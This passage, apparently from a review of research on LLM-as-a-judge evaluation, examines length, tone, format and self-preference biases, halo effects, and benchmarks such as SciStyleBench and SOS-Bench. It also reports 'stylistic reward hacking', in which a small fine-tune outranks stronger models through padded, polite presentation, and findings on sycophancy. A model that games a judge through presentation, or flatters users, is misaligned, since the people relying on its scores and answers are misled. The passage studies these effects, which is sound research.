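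The decomposition is useful, but entropy doesn't measure whether anybody wanted the information. An answer can contain many true, varied and unnecessary sentences. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the task is to decide whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an essay of more than 500 words on how one might decide, while people preferred a much shorter reply. A better test is whether the extra text helps the person who asked. By that test, a judge is right to prefer a complete answer to a truncated one but wrong to prefer a padded answer, and many other cases depend on the question.

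### Tone

Tone is harder to vary than length because confident or excited wording can change what an answer claims. The most systematic attempt so far is SciStyleBench, a benchmark about judging research ideas, from *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and prepared 15 versions of each, using DeepSeek-V3 to write the variants. Five versions change only the style, making the idea wordier, grander, more confident, more insistent on its novelty or more focused on applications. Three change the substance by removing the support for the idea, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. The rest are neutral controls or combine changes in style and substance, such as a hollow idea in visionary language.

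The Style Bias Index is the average absolute difference between the scores a judge gives to a restyled idea and to a plain paraphrase of it. (The published formula also subtracts a third version's score from both, but this cancels out.) The index was 0.57 points across four general-purpose judges. Because it ignores the direction of the difference, it doesn't show whether hype raises or lowers an idea's score, and random variation in a judge's scores also increases it.

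Clarity scores moved most, by 1.19 points. That is not very worrying, since clarity is partly a matter of presentation. The 0.70-point change in feasibility scores is harder to defend, because more confident wording doesn't make an experiment easier to run.

Ji and colleagues also tested style against substance directly. On average, the judges scored a sound, plainly worded idea above a weak, well-presented one only 55% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so this isn't equivalent to guessing. Results varied widely between judges. When they saw no background literature, the small model Qwen3.5-4B preferred the sound idea 94% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 1%. Telling the judges to take style into account raised the average only to 57%.

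Restyling had a moderate effect on which ideas a judge would pick, changing 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30. Some of these changes may have been justified. Annotators who checked 320 rewrites found that 93% kept the original substance, but for the most heavily hyped version they considered the quality unchanged in only 82.5% of pairs. Tone can also count against an answer. Feuer and colleagues, for example, measured a penalty for sarcasm.

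### Which corrections helped?

Soumik tested the debiasing methods on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, counting how often each judge matched the human label, including ties. With a simple prompt, agreement ranged from 58% to 66%. The main methods were:

- judging both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts differ;
- scoring five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, before the verdict;
- reasoning step by step before the verdict;
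- a combination of all three.

The combination worked best for three judges. It raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, from 58.0% to 69.5%, Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%, and Llama's by 4.5 points to 69.5%. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, no method made a statistically significant difference. Flash with the combined method had the highest agreement of any setup and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, a fifteenth as much as Claude.

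These gains did not carry over to LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. Judging each pair in both orders lowered agreement for all five judges, by up to 11 points, because it turned correct verdicts into ties. The combined method lowered Llama's agreement by 13 points. But step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's agreement by 13 points and did not lower any judge's agreement.

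Raising agreement did not necessarily reduce bias. The combined method improved Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but Claude's preference for markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Claude's length score rose from −0.12 to +0.14, and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but no method reduced length bias for all the judges.

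Some of Flash's improvement may come from declaring more ties. People declared a tie in 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons, while Flash did so in 4% with the simple prompt and 16% with the combined one. More ties can't explain Claude's gain, because Claude declared fewer with the combined prompt.

### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. It is hard to measure because a strong model's own answer may be the better one.

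*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared the verdicts of eight judge models with human votes from Chatbot Arena. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. A fair judge would probably have shown some gap too, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and many of the few votes for the other answer may have been noise.

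Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models using only answers of similar quality. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every model's answers to 100 AlpacaEval tasks from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. They then calculated

$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

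where $\rho$ is the share of equal pairs in which a judge chooses its own answer in both orders. The baseline, $\rho_{\text{null}}$, is how often it chooses a designated answer in both orders when two other models wrote the pair.

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest $\beta$, +0.307, and chose its own answer in 74% of pairs regardless of which answer came first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229. Models that judged quality well were not immune to these biases. Of the thirteen that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large, only three had a $\beta$ within 0.08 of zero.

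Having the judge choose a winner on each of five criteria and then taking the majority reduced $\beta$ by 31.5% on average in four of the most self-favouring models.

Under Yang and colleagues' own definition, subtracting the baseline cannot remove a judge's general preference for a certain style, although they argue that it does. The formula includes each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so $\rho_{\text{null}}$ equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that always prefers headings therefore gets the same baseline as a judge that always prefers answers without them. If a judge prefers headings and also writes with them, it will get a positive $\beta$ even if it would prefer other models' headings just as strongly. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate self-preference from the style and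 training that related models share.

### Self-preference or familiar style?

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

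where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading those before it. The better a model can predict a text, the lower the perplexity, and a model's own outputs naturally tend to score low. Most of the judges that Wataoka and colleagues examined favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and did so about equally for their own text and for other models'. GPT-4, which had shown the strongest self-preference, was not among them because its probabilities weren't available.

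Later tests suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of judges that compare answers in different languages, the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) grouped outputs by perplexity and, among the most familiar outputs, still found self-preference on coding tasks but hardly any on health questions. Self-preference was stronger when the judge correctly identified an output as its own.

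Judges may recognise their own answers mostly by style. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing some words with synonyms reduced both self-recognition and self-preference. Having the judge paraphrase its competitor's whole answer should have removed the difference in style, but it increased both. The paper attributes this to judges also favouring answers they agree with, which matters more once the stylistic clues are gone. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic clues by having judges rate selections that models had made instead of text they had written. Self-preference was then no longer significant after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges.

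Hiding the names of the models is a weak safeguard. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and it favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%.

Self-preference and style bias are easy to confuse because a model's training shapes both how it writes and what it prefers. If a judge repeatedly chooses its own well-formatted answers, it may favour them because they are its own or because of their formatting. Conversely, if most of the markdown answers in a benchmark come from the judge's own model family, self-preference will look like a preference for markdown. Soumik's formatting pairs avoid this second problem because the same model wrote both versions.

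If a judge favours answers from its own model family, a benchmark's operator can use a judge from another company. That won't help with a bias that different companies' models share, such as the preference for markdown that judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all showed in Soumik's test.

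## Does style outweigh errors of fact and safety?

A judge that prefers markdown and long answers does limited harm as long as it still penalizes false or dangerous answers. To test whether it does, researchers need answers with known faults. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) made a set of such answers and had people and models compare them.

### Answers with known faults

Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. There were six kinds of answer, each written at about 100 words and at about 50. One kind was correct. Three contained factual errors, with one minor error in the first, about three minor errors in the second and about three major errors in the third. The other two were accurate but imitated learners of English, one with a few spelling mistakes and the other with at least five serious grammar mistakes.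 The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those in which GPT-4 had not made the required mistakes.

Showing every pair in both orders made 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and a pool of 377 crowdworkers judged all of them. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings that started at 1,000.

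| Answer (about 100 words unless noted) | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Serious grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
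| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Both models rated answers with major factual errors above accurate answers in bad English, while the experts did the opposite. The experts' ratings are imprecise because they come from few comparisons, but the gap of 216 points implies they would choose the ungrammatical answer about 78% of the time. In the paper's example about stress, the answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The ungrammatical answer recommends exercise, sleep and healthy food.

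GPT-4 also rated answers with several minor errors above correct answers of half the length. This preference is easier to defend, since the judge prompt listed the level of detail as a criterion. GPT-4 did penalise false statements, and it penalised several major errors more than brevity but slightly less than bad grammar. Compared with the correct answer, the score fell by 67 points for one minor error, 276 for several minor errors, 386 for halving the length, 621 for several major errors and 711 for bad grammar.

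The two models agreed with each other (kappa 0.51) much more than either agreed with the crowdworkers or experts (0.09 to 0.14). The human ratings are a weak standard for comparison, because the crowdworkers and experts had a kappa of only 0.08 with each other. Still, the two models came from different companies and evidently shared preferences that the people did not.

### Did GPT-4 miss the errors?

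A judge can favour a false answer because it misses the error or gives it little weight. Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language in three separate prompts. On accuracy, GPT-4 rated the short correct answers at 1158, the ungrammatical answers at 1018, those with several minor errors at 993 and those with major errors at 794. GPT-4 could therefore largely tell which answers were accurate, but its overall verdicts didn't reflect this. In its written explanations, it sometimes pointed out major errors in an answer and still preferred that answer to a short correct one.

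When GPT-4 gave all three ratings in response to a single prompt, the accuracy rating of the ungrammatical answers fell from 1018 to 911, below that of the answers with several minor factual errors, which rose to 1054. The facts in the answers had not changed, and the prompt included an instruction to consider each quality independently.

When a rater's general impression affects the scores for specific qualities, psychologists call it a halo effect, a term from a 1920 paper by Edward Thorndike. The effect complicates any experiment in which a judge gives one reply several scores, including the best-known experiment on style and substance in LLM judges.

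### What predicts the overall verdict?

Feuer and colleagues (ICLR 2025) rewrote the Arena-Hard-Auto prompt so that the judge compared two answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. They instructed the judge to keep the criteria separate, not to favour longer answers, and to declare a tie when in doubt, but they did not specify how much each criterion should count.

About ten models wrote the answers. Most were fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and the others included several GPT models and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. The judges were four models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each judge, Feuer and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' scores on each criterion and their overall scores, then averaged the correlations.

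| Criterion | What the prompt asked for | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Varied vocabulary, a friendly tone, no formulaic lists or summaries | 0.999 |
| Completeness | All the information that the reader needs | 0.963 |
| Correctness | Accurate facts, no typos, all instructions followed | 0.881 |
| Safety | No answer to the harmful or illegal parts of a request | 0.727 |
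| Conciseness | No rambling or unnecessary detail | 0.114 |

Every judge ranked the models in the same order by style as by overall score. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges implicitly reweight the criteria in favour of style and completeness. This would explain why one of the 8B fine-tunes outranked GPT-4. They describe the fine-tune's answers as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite" and call the behaviour stylistic reward hacking.

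The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. They compare models' average scores, so they can't show what decided any single comparison. Models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most others, especially in a set that runs from OPT-125M to GPT-4, and even the 0.881 for correctness is high. With ten models, a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value from about 0.56 to 0.97, so the exact order of completeness, correctness and safety is uncertain.

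The bigger problem is the halo effect. The judge gave all six verdicts in one reply, with style last before the overall verdict. It may have favoured one answer from the start and scored its style accordingly. In that case, the style score would not help explain the overall verdict.

The winning model's writing provides some evidence for this. The prompt defined good style as avoiding generic introductions, long lists and pat summaries. The model's sample answer in the paper opens with "What a fantastic idea!", includes six lists, and ends with a summary and "Good luck!". A judge that applied the definition should have marked this down. One sample isn't conclusive, but the "style" score seems to have measured general approval, or a liking for typical chatbot prose.

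The low figure for conciseness is more convincing. A halo effect would have raised it along with the other scores, so the judges evidently identified which answers were wordy. They gave conciseness very little weight, although the prompt listed it as one of five criteria.

### How much does separate scoring help?

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) later measured the halo effect more directly by having twelve judges mark student essays on several criteria. It defined halo as the correlation that remained between a judge's scores on different criteria after accounting for the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of each criterion. In a test with six of the cheaper judges, asking about each criterion in a separate request lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16.

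Trained people also show a halo effect, and theirs was larger than the judges' on two sets of English essays. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second, while the two human raters had halos of 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli treats the comparison as unresolved because an earlier analysis, which compared judges and people on different essays, had given the opposite result. But separate scoring requires few enough resources to use anyway, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) adopted it as the main method partly because of halo effects.

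### Five criteria, about three factors

Feuer and colleagues also examined 12,000 individual judgments from GPT-4o. They used factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations between the observed scores. A criterion's loading is its correlation with one factor. Its communality is the share of its variation that all the factors together account for.

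Three factors explained about 64% of the variation. The largest, which the researchers named Quality, had almost equal loadings for correctness (0.81), completeness (0.84) and style (0.81). A smaller Accuracy factor depended most on correctness (0.57), and a Brevity factor depended mainly on conciseness (0.60).

The factor analysis implies a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style, calculated by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. When GPT-4o scored an answer higher on correctness, it usually scored it higher on style too. Some of this correlation is probably real, since an answer that misunderstands the question can fail on both counts. But it is also consistent with a halo effect, and the analysis has no independent measure of correctness that could distinguish between these explanations.

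Safety was the outlier, with a communality of just 0.041. Feuer and colleagues find this troubling because it suggests that safety judgments are almost unrelated to judgments on the other criteria. A simpler explanation is that few of the prompts raise a safety issue. Most are technical, and two harmless answers to a programming question should tie on safety. Most models did receive nearly identical safety scores.

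These experiments therefore provide little support for the paper's claim that judges put style above safety. To support it, the experiments would have to show judges dangerous answers and find that they prefer them for their presentation. Research on safety judges comes closer to testing this. The analysis does support the more modest conclusion that a high Arena-Hard-Auto score is hardly any evidence that a model is safe, because the benchmark rarely tests safety.

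### One false fact against a change of tone

In their second experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the answers themselves. They took those of the highest-scoring model, made the same kind of change to every answer, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. They report the loss as a percentage of the model's original score:

- For bland answers, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the text with as few different words as possible. The score fell by 8%.
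- For wrong answers, the researchers changed one important fact in each by hand. The score fell by 13%.
- For concise answers, GPT-4o-mini shortened the text as much as it could. The score fell by 63%.
- For sarcastic answers, GPT-4o-mini made the tone rude and jeering. The score fell by 96%.

A model that originally scored 50% would drop to about 44% if every answer contained a false statement, and to 2% if its tone were sarcastic.

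The gap is large, but the changes differed greatly in size. In the paper's example, a user asks about building a chatbot that can answer questions from data files and PDFs. The wrong version changes one bullet point in a reply of several hundred words, which now advises against putting the extracted data into a consistent format. That is bad advice, but most of the answer is unaffected. The sarcastic version changes nearly every line, starting with "Oh, what a groundbreaking revelation!"

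The rewrites also removed substance, although GPT-4o-mini was told to preserve the meaning. The original step-by-step plan lists several suitable software libraries, while the sarcastic one has only a remark that the options are endless. The instructions for the concise version explicitly called for removing helpful tips and code comments. Part of the 63% loss is probably a fair penalty for missing content. Brief answers also did badly with people in the study by Hu and colleagues.

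A better comparison would vary the amount of each fault, as Wu and Aji did with factual errors. Their results suggest that a single minor error should lower a score slightly and several major ones should lower it a lot. A 13% loss may be reasonable if the chatbot example is typical, but it is far too small if most of the other changes reversed the main point of an answer, and one example isn't enough to tell which is true.

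Win rates can also make a mild preference look extreme, because they mostly measure how often an answer loses, not by how much. If two answers contain the same facts but one is rude, most readers would choose the polite one nearly every time, even if they didn't mind the rudeness much. Feuer and colleagues reasonably argue that sarcasm is a minor breach of helpfulness, whereas a wrong answer is a serious breach of honesty. But without human votes on the same edited answers, we can't tell whether people would have been more lenient towards the sarcasm or harsher on the errors.

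The small loss for wrong answers is still a practical problem, whatever the right penalty is, because a developer could release a model that makes a false statement in every reply and recover the lost points by improving its presentation. On AlpacaEval, asking a model for wordier answers moved its win rate by far more than 6 or 7 points. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o-mini missed the errors or noticed them and gave them little weight. A stronger judge might help in the first case, but in the second the operator would also have to change how the judge weighs errors.

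### Adding references backfired

Adding references to answers did not help, which suggests that judges do not simply reward anything that looks impressive. Earlier research had reported that judges have an authority bias, meaning that they treat references as a sign of quality even when the references are irrelevant. Feuer and colleagues tried to exploit this bias in two ways, with GPT-4o-mini judging answers from another Llama 3 fine-tune.

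The researchers first sorted the prompts into 11 broad subjects, such as cybersecurity, and added real references on the subject to the end of each answer. The score fell by 49%. In a more careful attempt, they chose five to seven references to match GPT-4's answer to each question and spread them through the text as formal citations. The score fell by 48%. The judge often called the citations unnecessary.

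So judges don't reward every surface feature, or every way of making an answer longer. The criticism was also partly fair, because the references didn't always relate to what the answer said. Even so, adding genuine references reduced one model's score by a percentage nearly four times as large as the reduction from adding a false statement to the other model's answers. Both results would make sense if the judge mainly penalises answers that don't look like a normal chatbot reply, since heavy citation or sarcasm makes an answer look unusual and one wrong bullet point does not.

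### Do verdicts follow from the criteria?

A year later, some of the same researchers published *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025). They used Arena-Hard-Auto with nearly the same five-criterion prompt and measured schematic adherence, their term for how well a judge's scores on the criteria predict its overall verdict.

For comparison $i$, let $f_{ij}$ be the judge's score on criterion $j$ and $o_i$ its overall verdict, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers fit a regression

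$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of each criterion and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the criteria don't predict. The fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i-\hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i-\bar{o})^2}$$

with $\hat{o}_i$ as the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ as the average one. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the criteria fully determine the verdict, and 0 means that they don't help to predict it. A second version of the regression adds squares and products of the scores, so that correctness, for instance, can matter more when completeness is low. The paper uses whichever version fits better.

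| Judge | Share of variation in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B are open models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. When DeepSeek-R1-32B judged without reasoning, its scores on the individual criteria barely predicted which answer it would prefer overall.

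Feuer, Tseng and colleagues interpret this as judges failing to follow their rubric. That is probably part of the explanation, but the new prompt also instructed the judge to consider how much each criterion should count for the question before giving an overall verdict. A judge that gives correctness more weight on a maths problem and style more weight on a poem is following the prompt. The regression uses one set of weights for all the questions, so it counts these changes in weight as unexplained variation, which lowers $R^2$.

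Technical failures may also have contributed. When the software couldn't find a score in the judge's reply, it recorded "no preference", which happened for 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores, depending on the setting. These failures can't explain all the results, since more than half of the variation was unexplained for QwQ-32B, which had failure rates of about 5% or less.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no readable safety score in 33% of cases, compared with 0.1% for correctness. This is consistent with the judge often finding nothing about safety to assess.

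### Are the criteria distinct?

The second main finding is that the criteria were hard to tell apart. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. The paper calls this factor collapse, meaning that a rubric meant to measure five qualities in effect measures about one.

To summarise such problems, the researchers propose an index of psychometric validity, that is, of whether the criteria give consistent scores and measure different things:

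$$R_{\text{psych}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\bar{\alpha} + \overline{\text{CLR}} + 1 - \overline{\text{HTMT}}\right)$$

Each bar shows an average. Cronbach's alpha ($\alpha$) is high when a criterion's scores on different questions rise and fall together. The cross-loading ratio (CLR), rescaled to between 0 and 1, is high when each criterion mainly reflects its own hidden factor. The heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares the correlations between criteria with those within each criterion, so it is low when the criteria are distinct.

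A low index is a useful warning that a rubric may be redundant, but the paper reads too much into it. It converts the index into an uncertainty in the judge's scores with the formula $4\sqrt{1-R_{\text{psych}}}$, so an index of 0.75 would give an uncertainty of 2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper treats this as a sign of how much scores could vary between repeated runs, but the formula uses no data from repeated runs. A judge could give identical scores every time and still have a low index because its criteria overlap.

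Feuer, Tseng and colleagues checked whether scoring the criteria together had caused the collapse. When judges scored correctness, conciseness or style alone, the scores changed dramatically but the ranking of the models barely did. They concluded that joint scoring was not the cause. This is only partly convincing, because a large halo effect can leave rankings unchanged when the models differ widely in ability. Wu and Aji, and later Sunkavalli, looked at the scores themselves and found that separate scoring did make a difference.

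### How a ranking hides the disagreement

The unexplained variation almost disappears once Arena-Hard-Auto turns verdicts into a ranking. The linear regression then has an $R^2$ of 0.998 and the more complex one 1.000. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that preferences are consistent. The conversion also discards detail by turning the five-point verdicts into wins and losses, with strong preferences counting three times as much as slight ones.

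Averaging alone could produce much the same effect, even without the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the criteria explain only 10% of the variation in single verdicts, half of this comes from lasting differences between models, and the remaining 90% is random. Averaging over 500 questions shrinks the random part to $0.9/500$, or 0.0018, while the differences between models stay at 0.05. The criteria would then explain about 97% of the variation in the models' average scores. The perfect fit of the complex regression may mean even less. The regression has 21 coefficients, so if the researchers fitted it to one score for each of about a dozen models, it would match any data exactly.

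Averaging removes only the random part of the unexplained variation, and the regression can't show how much is random and how much is a consistent preference for certain models. Showing a judge the same comparison several times would help separate the two.

### Does the follow-up support the first paper?

It supports the claim that a judge's overall verdict does not faithfully summarize the rubric, but undermines the more specific claim that style drives the verdict. The regression's weights are fitted to each judge's verdicts, so a judge that always copied its style score into its overall verdict would have perfect schematic adherence. But for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which were in both studies, all five criteria together left 26% and 45% of the variation in verdicts unexplained, respectively. Averaging must therefore account for much of the 0.999 correlation in the first paper, although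 the new instruction about weights may explain part of the difference between the studies.

Under factor collapse, a judge's scores for correctness and style are nearly interchangeable, and both may reflect the same general impression. It then makes little sense to ask which one the judge weighs more heavily.

Wu and Aji's experiment avoids this problem because they knew which answers were wrong without asking a judge. Their results are better evidence that presentation can outweigh facts, at least for two judges from 2023 and for errors as blatant as the one about ten cups of coffee a day. Feuer and colleagues' edited answers have the same advantage, although the changes were unequal. The correlations between criteria are weaker evidence because a judge's "correctness" score is only its opinion. Feuer and colleagues needed questions with known answers to check whether models that win on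 judged benchmarks are more accurate, so they collected such questions in SOS-Bench.

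## Do higher judge scores mean better-aligned models?

Feuer and colleagues' data support the claim that a model can gain a lot on a judged benchmark while barely improving, or even getting worse, on tests with answer keys. This is narrower than their stated conclusion that LLM-judge preferences "do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge ...". When researchers compare models of very different ability, the two kinds of score mostly rise together.

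### What SOS-Bench contains

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench (short for "Substance Outweighs Style") entirely from 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 items in total. They sorted the benchmarks into three groups, one for each part of the "helpful, honest and harmless" definition of alignment.

| Group | Stands in for | Items | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Honesty | 22,550 | MMLU-Pro (12,000), BIG-Bench Hard (6,750) |
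| Instruction following | Helpfulness | 740 | IFEval (540), part of LiveBench (200) |
| Safety | Harmlessness | 129,090 | BBQ (58,500), SALAD-Bench (30,400), JailbreakHub (15,100) |

Under their definition, model A is better aligned than model B if it does significantly better on all three groups. This avoids having to weigh safety against knowledge, but it leaves many pairs of models unranked, since a model that gains on safety and loses on knowledge counts as neither better nor worse aligned.

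The groups differ greatly in size. The published margins of error match those from pooling all the items in a group, so each test apparently counts in proportion to its size. The margin is about 0.3 percentage points for safety and about 3.5 for instruction following. Two models therefore have to differ by about 5 points on instruction following before the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, or somewhat less if you compare their answers question by question.

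### Eight models are too few

The paper's best-known correlations come from four public leaderboards, not SOS-Bench. Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight top-performing models on these leaderboards. Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena measure preference, while Stanford University's HELM and the regularly updated LiveBench mostly use questions with known answers.

| Leaderboards | Correlation | 95% interval |
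|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

The paper gives only the correlations. The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation for a correlation $r$ across $n$ models:

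$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto, $\operatorname{arctanh}(0.40)$ is 0.424 and the margin is $1.96/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.877. The range is therefore −0.453 to 1.300, which converts back to correlations from −0.42 to 0.86.

These figures don't justify the claim that the two leaderboards "do not correlate", because the leaderboards could be strongly related, unrelated or even somewhat opposed. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.40 from zero would take about 25 models. HELM and LiveBench mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so even a precise correlation would be weak evidence about safety.

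Small samples have misled other researchers too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared safety tests for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. With seven models, two of the tests had a rank correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random samples of seven from those 18 models gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

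The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) reports scores for 23 models on Arena-Hard-Auto and on IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows precise instructions. Across all 23 models, the two scores correlate at 0.83. The correlation is about zero across the eight models that ranked highest on Chatbot Arena, but 0.95 across the eight that scored highest on Arena-Hard-Auto, even though the two groups share six models. The difference comes from the other two models in each group. The Chatbot Arena group includes two Llama models that did extremely well on IFEval but less well on Arena-Hard-Auto, and the other group has a Gemini model and a Qwen model in their place.

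Top models tend to have similar scores, so noise in the judging can reorder them. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, three identical runs of the Arena-Hard judge placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. This noise weakens any correlation between judge scores and results on another test.

Feuer and colleagues also cite BenchBench, a leaderboard that scores benchmarks by how well they agree with a chosen reference group. When the group consisted of tests with answer keys, the best of those tests scored 2.2 and the best preference benchmark scored only 0.69. When the group consisted of preference benchmarks, the best of them scored 1.8 and the best test with an answer key scored 1.4, a much smaller gap. They point out that agreement doesn't show which kind of benchmark to trust.

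### Judged scores and general ability

Comparing models across a wide range of ability gives very different results. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks intended to measure safety actually measure how capable a model is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and combined them using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark.

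Ren and colleagues classed MT-Bench as an alignment benchmark and found that its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with models' general capability. The correlation was 0.62 for Chatbot Arena and averaged 0.68 for the capability tests, so MT-Bench scores followed general capability about as closely as scores on an ordinary capability test would. Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined had this problem. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

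Feuer and colleagues object that judged scores are only weakly related to scores on tests with answer keys, while Ren and colleagues object that the two are too closely related. The range of models each group tested probably explains most of this apparent contradiction. The sample in *Safetywashing* runs from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to the far larger Mixtral 8x22B, which is better at nearly everything. General ability varies much less among the eight leading models in Feuer and colleagues' sample, so whatever else the judge rewards has more influence on their ranking.

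The data from Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. They found that benchmarks agreed less with Chatbot Arena than the benchmarks' makers had reported (AlpacaEval's correlation was 0.76, for example), and suggest that the stronger models in their sample were harder to tell apart. Part of the drop may also come from their use of a Chatbot Arena ranking that adjusts for style. IFEval, which needs no judge, had a correlation of 0.92 with that ranking, about the same as Arena-Hard-Auto's 0.91.

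For helpfulness, capability can reasonably count as part of alignment, because a model has to understand what people want before it can do it. But more capable models did worse on some safety properties. *Safetywashing* found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and avoiding sycophancy (repeating whatever answer the user prefers). The correlation was between −0.81 and −0.88 for lacking knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

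These figures also limit how MT-Bench and sycophancy can be related to each other. If two measures $x$ and $y$ have known correlations with a third measure $z$, the correlation between $x$ and $y$ must lie within

$$r_{xz}r_{yz} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}$$

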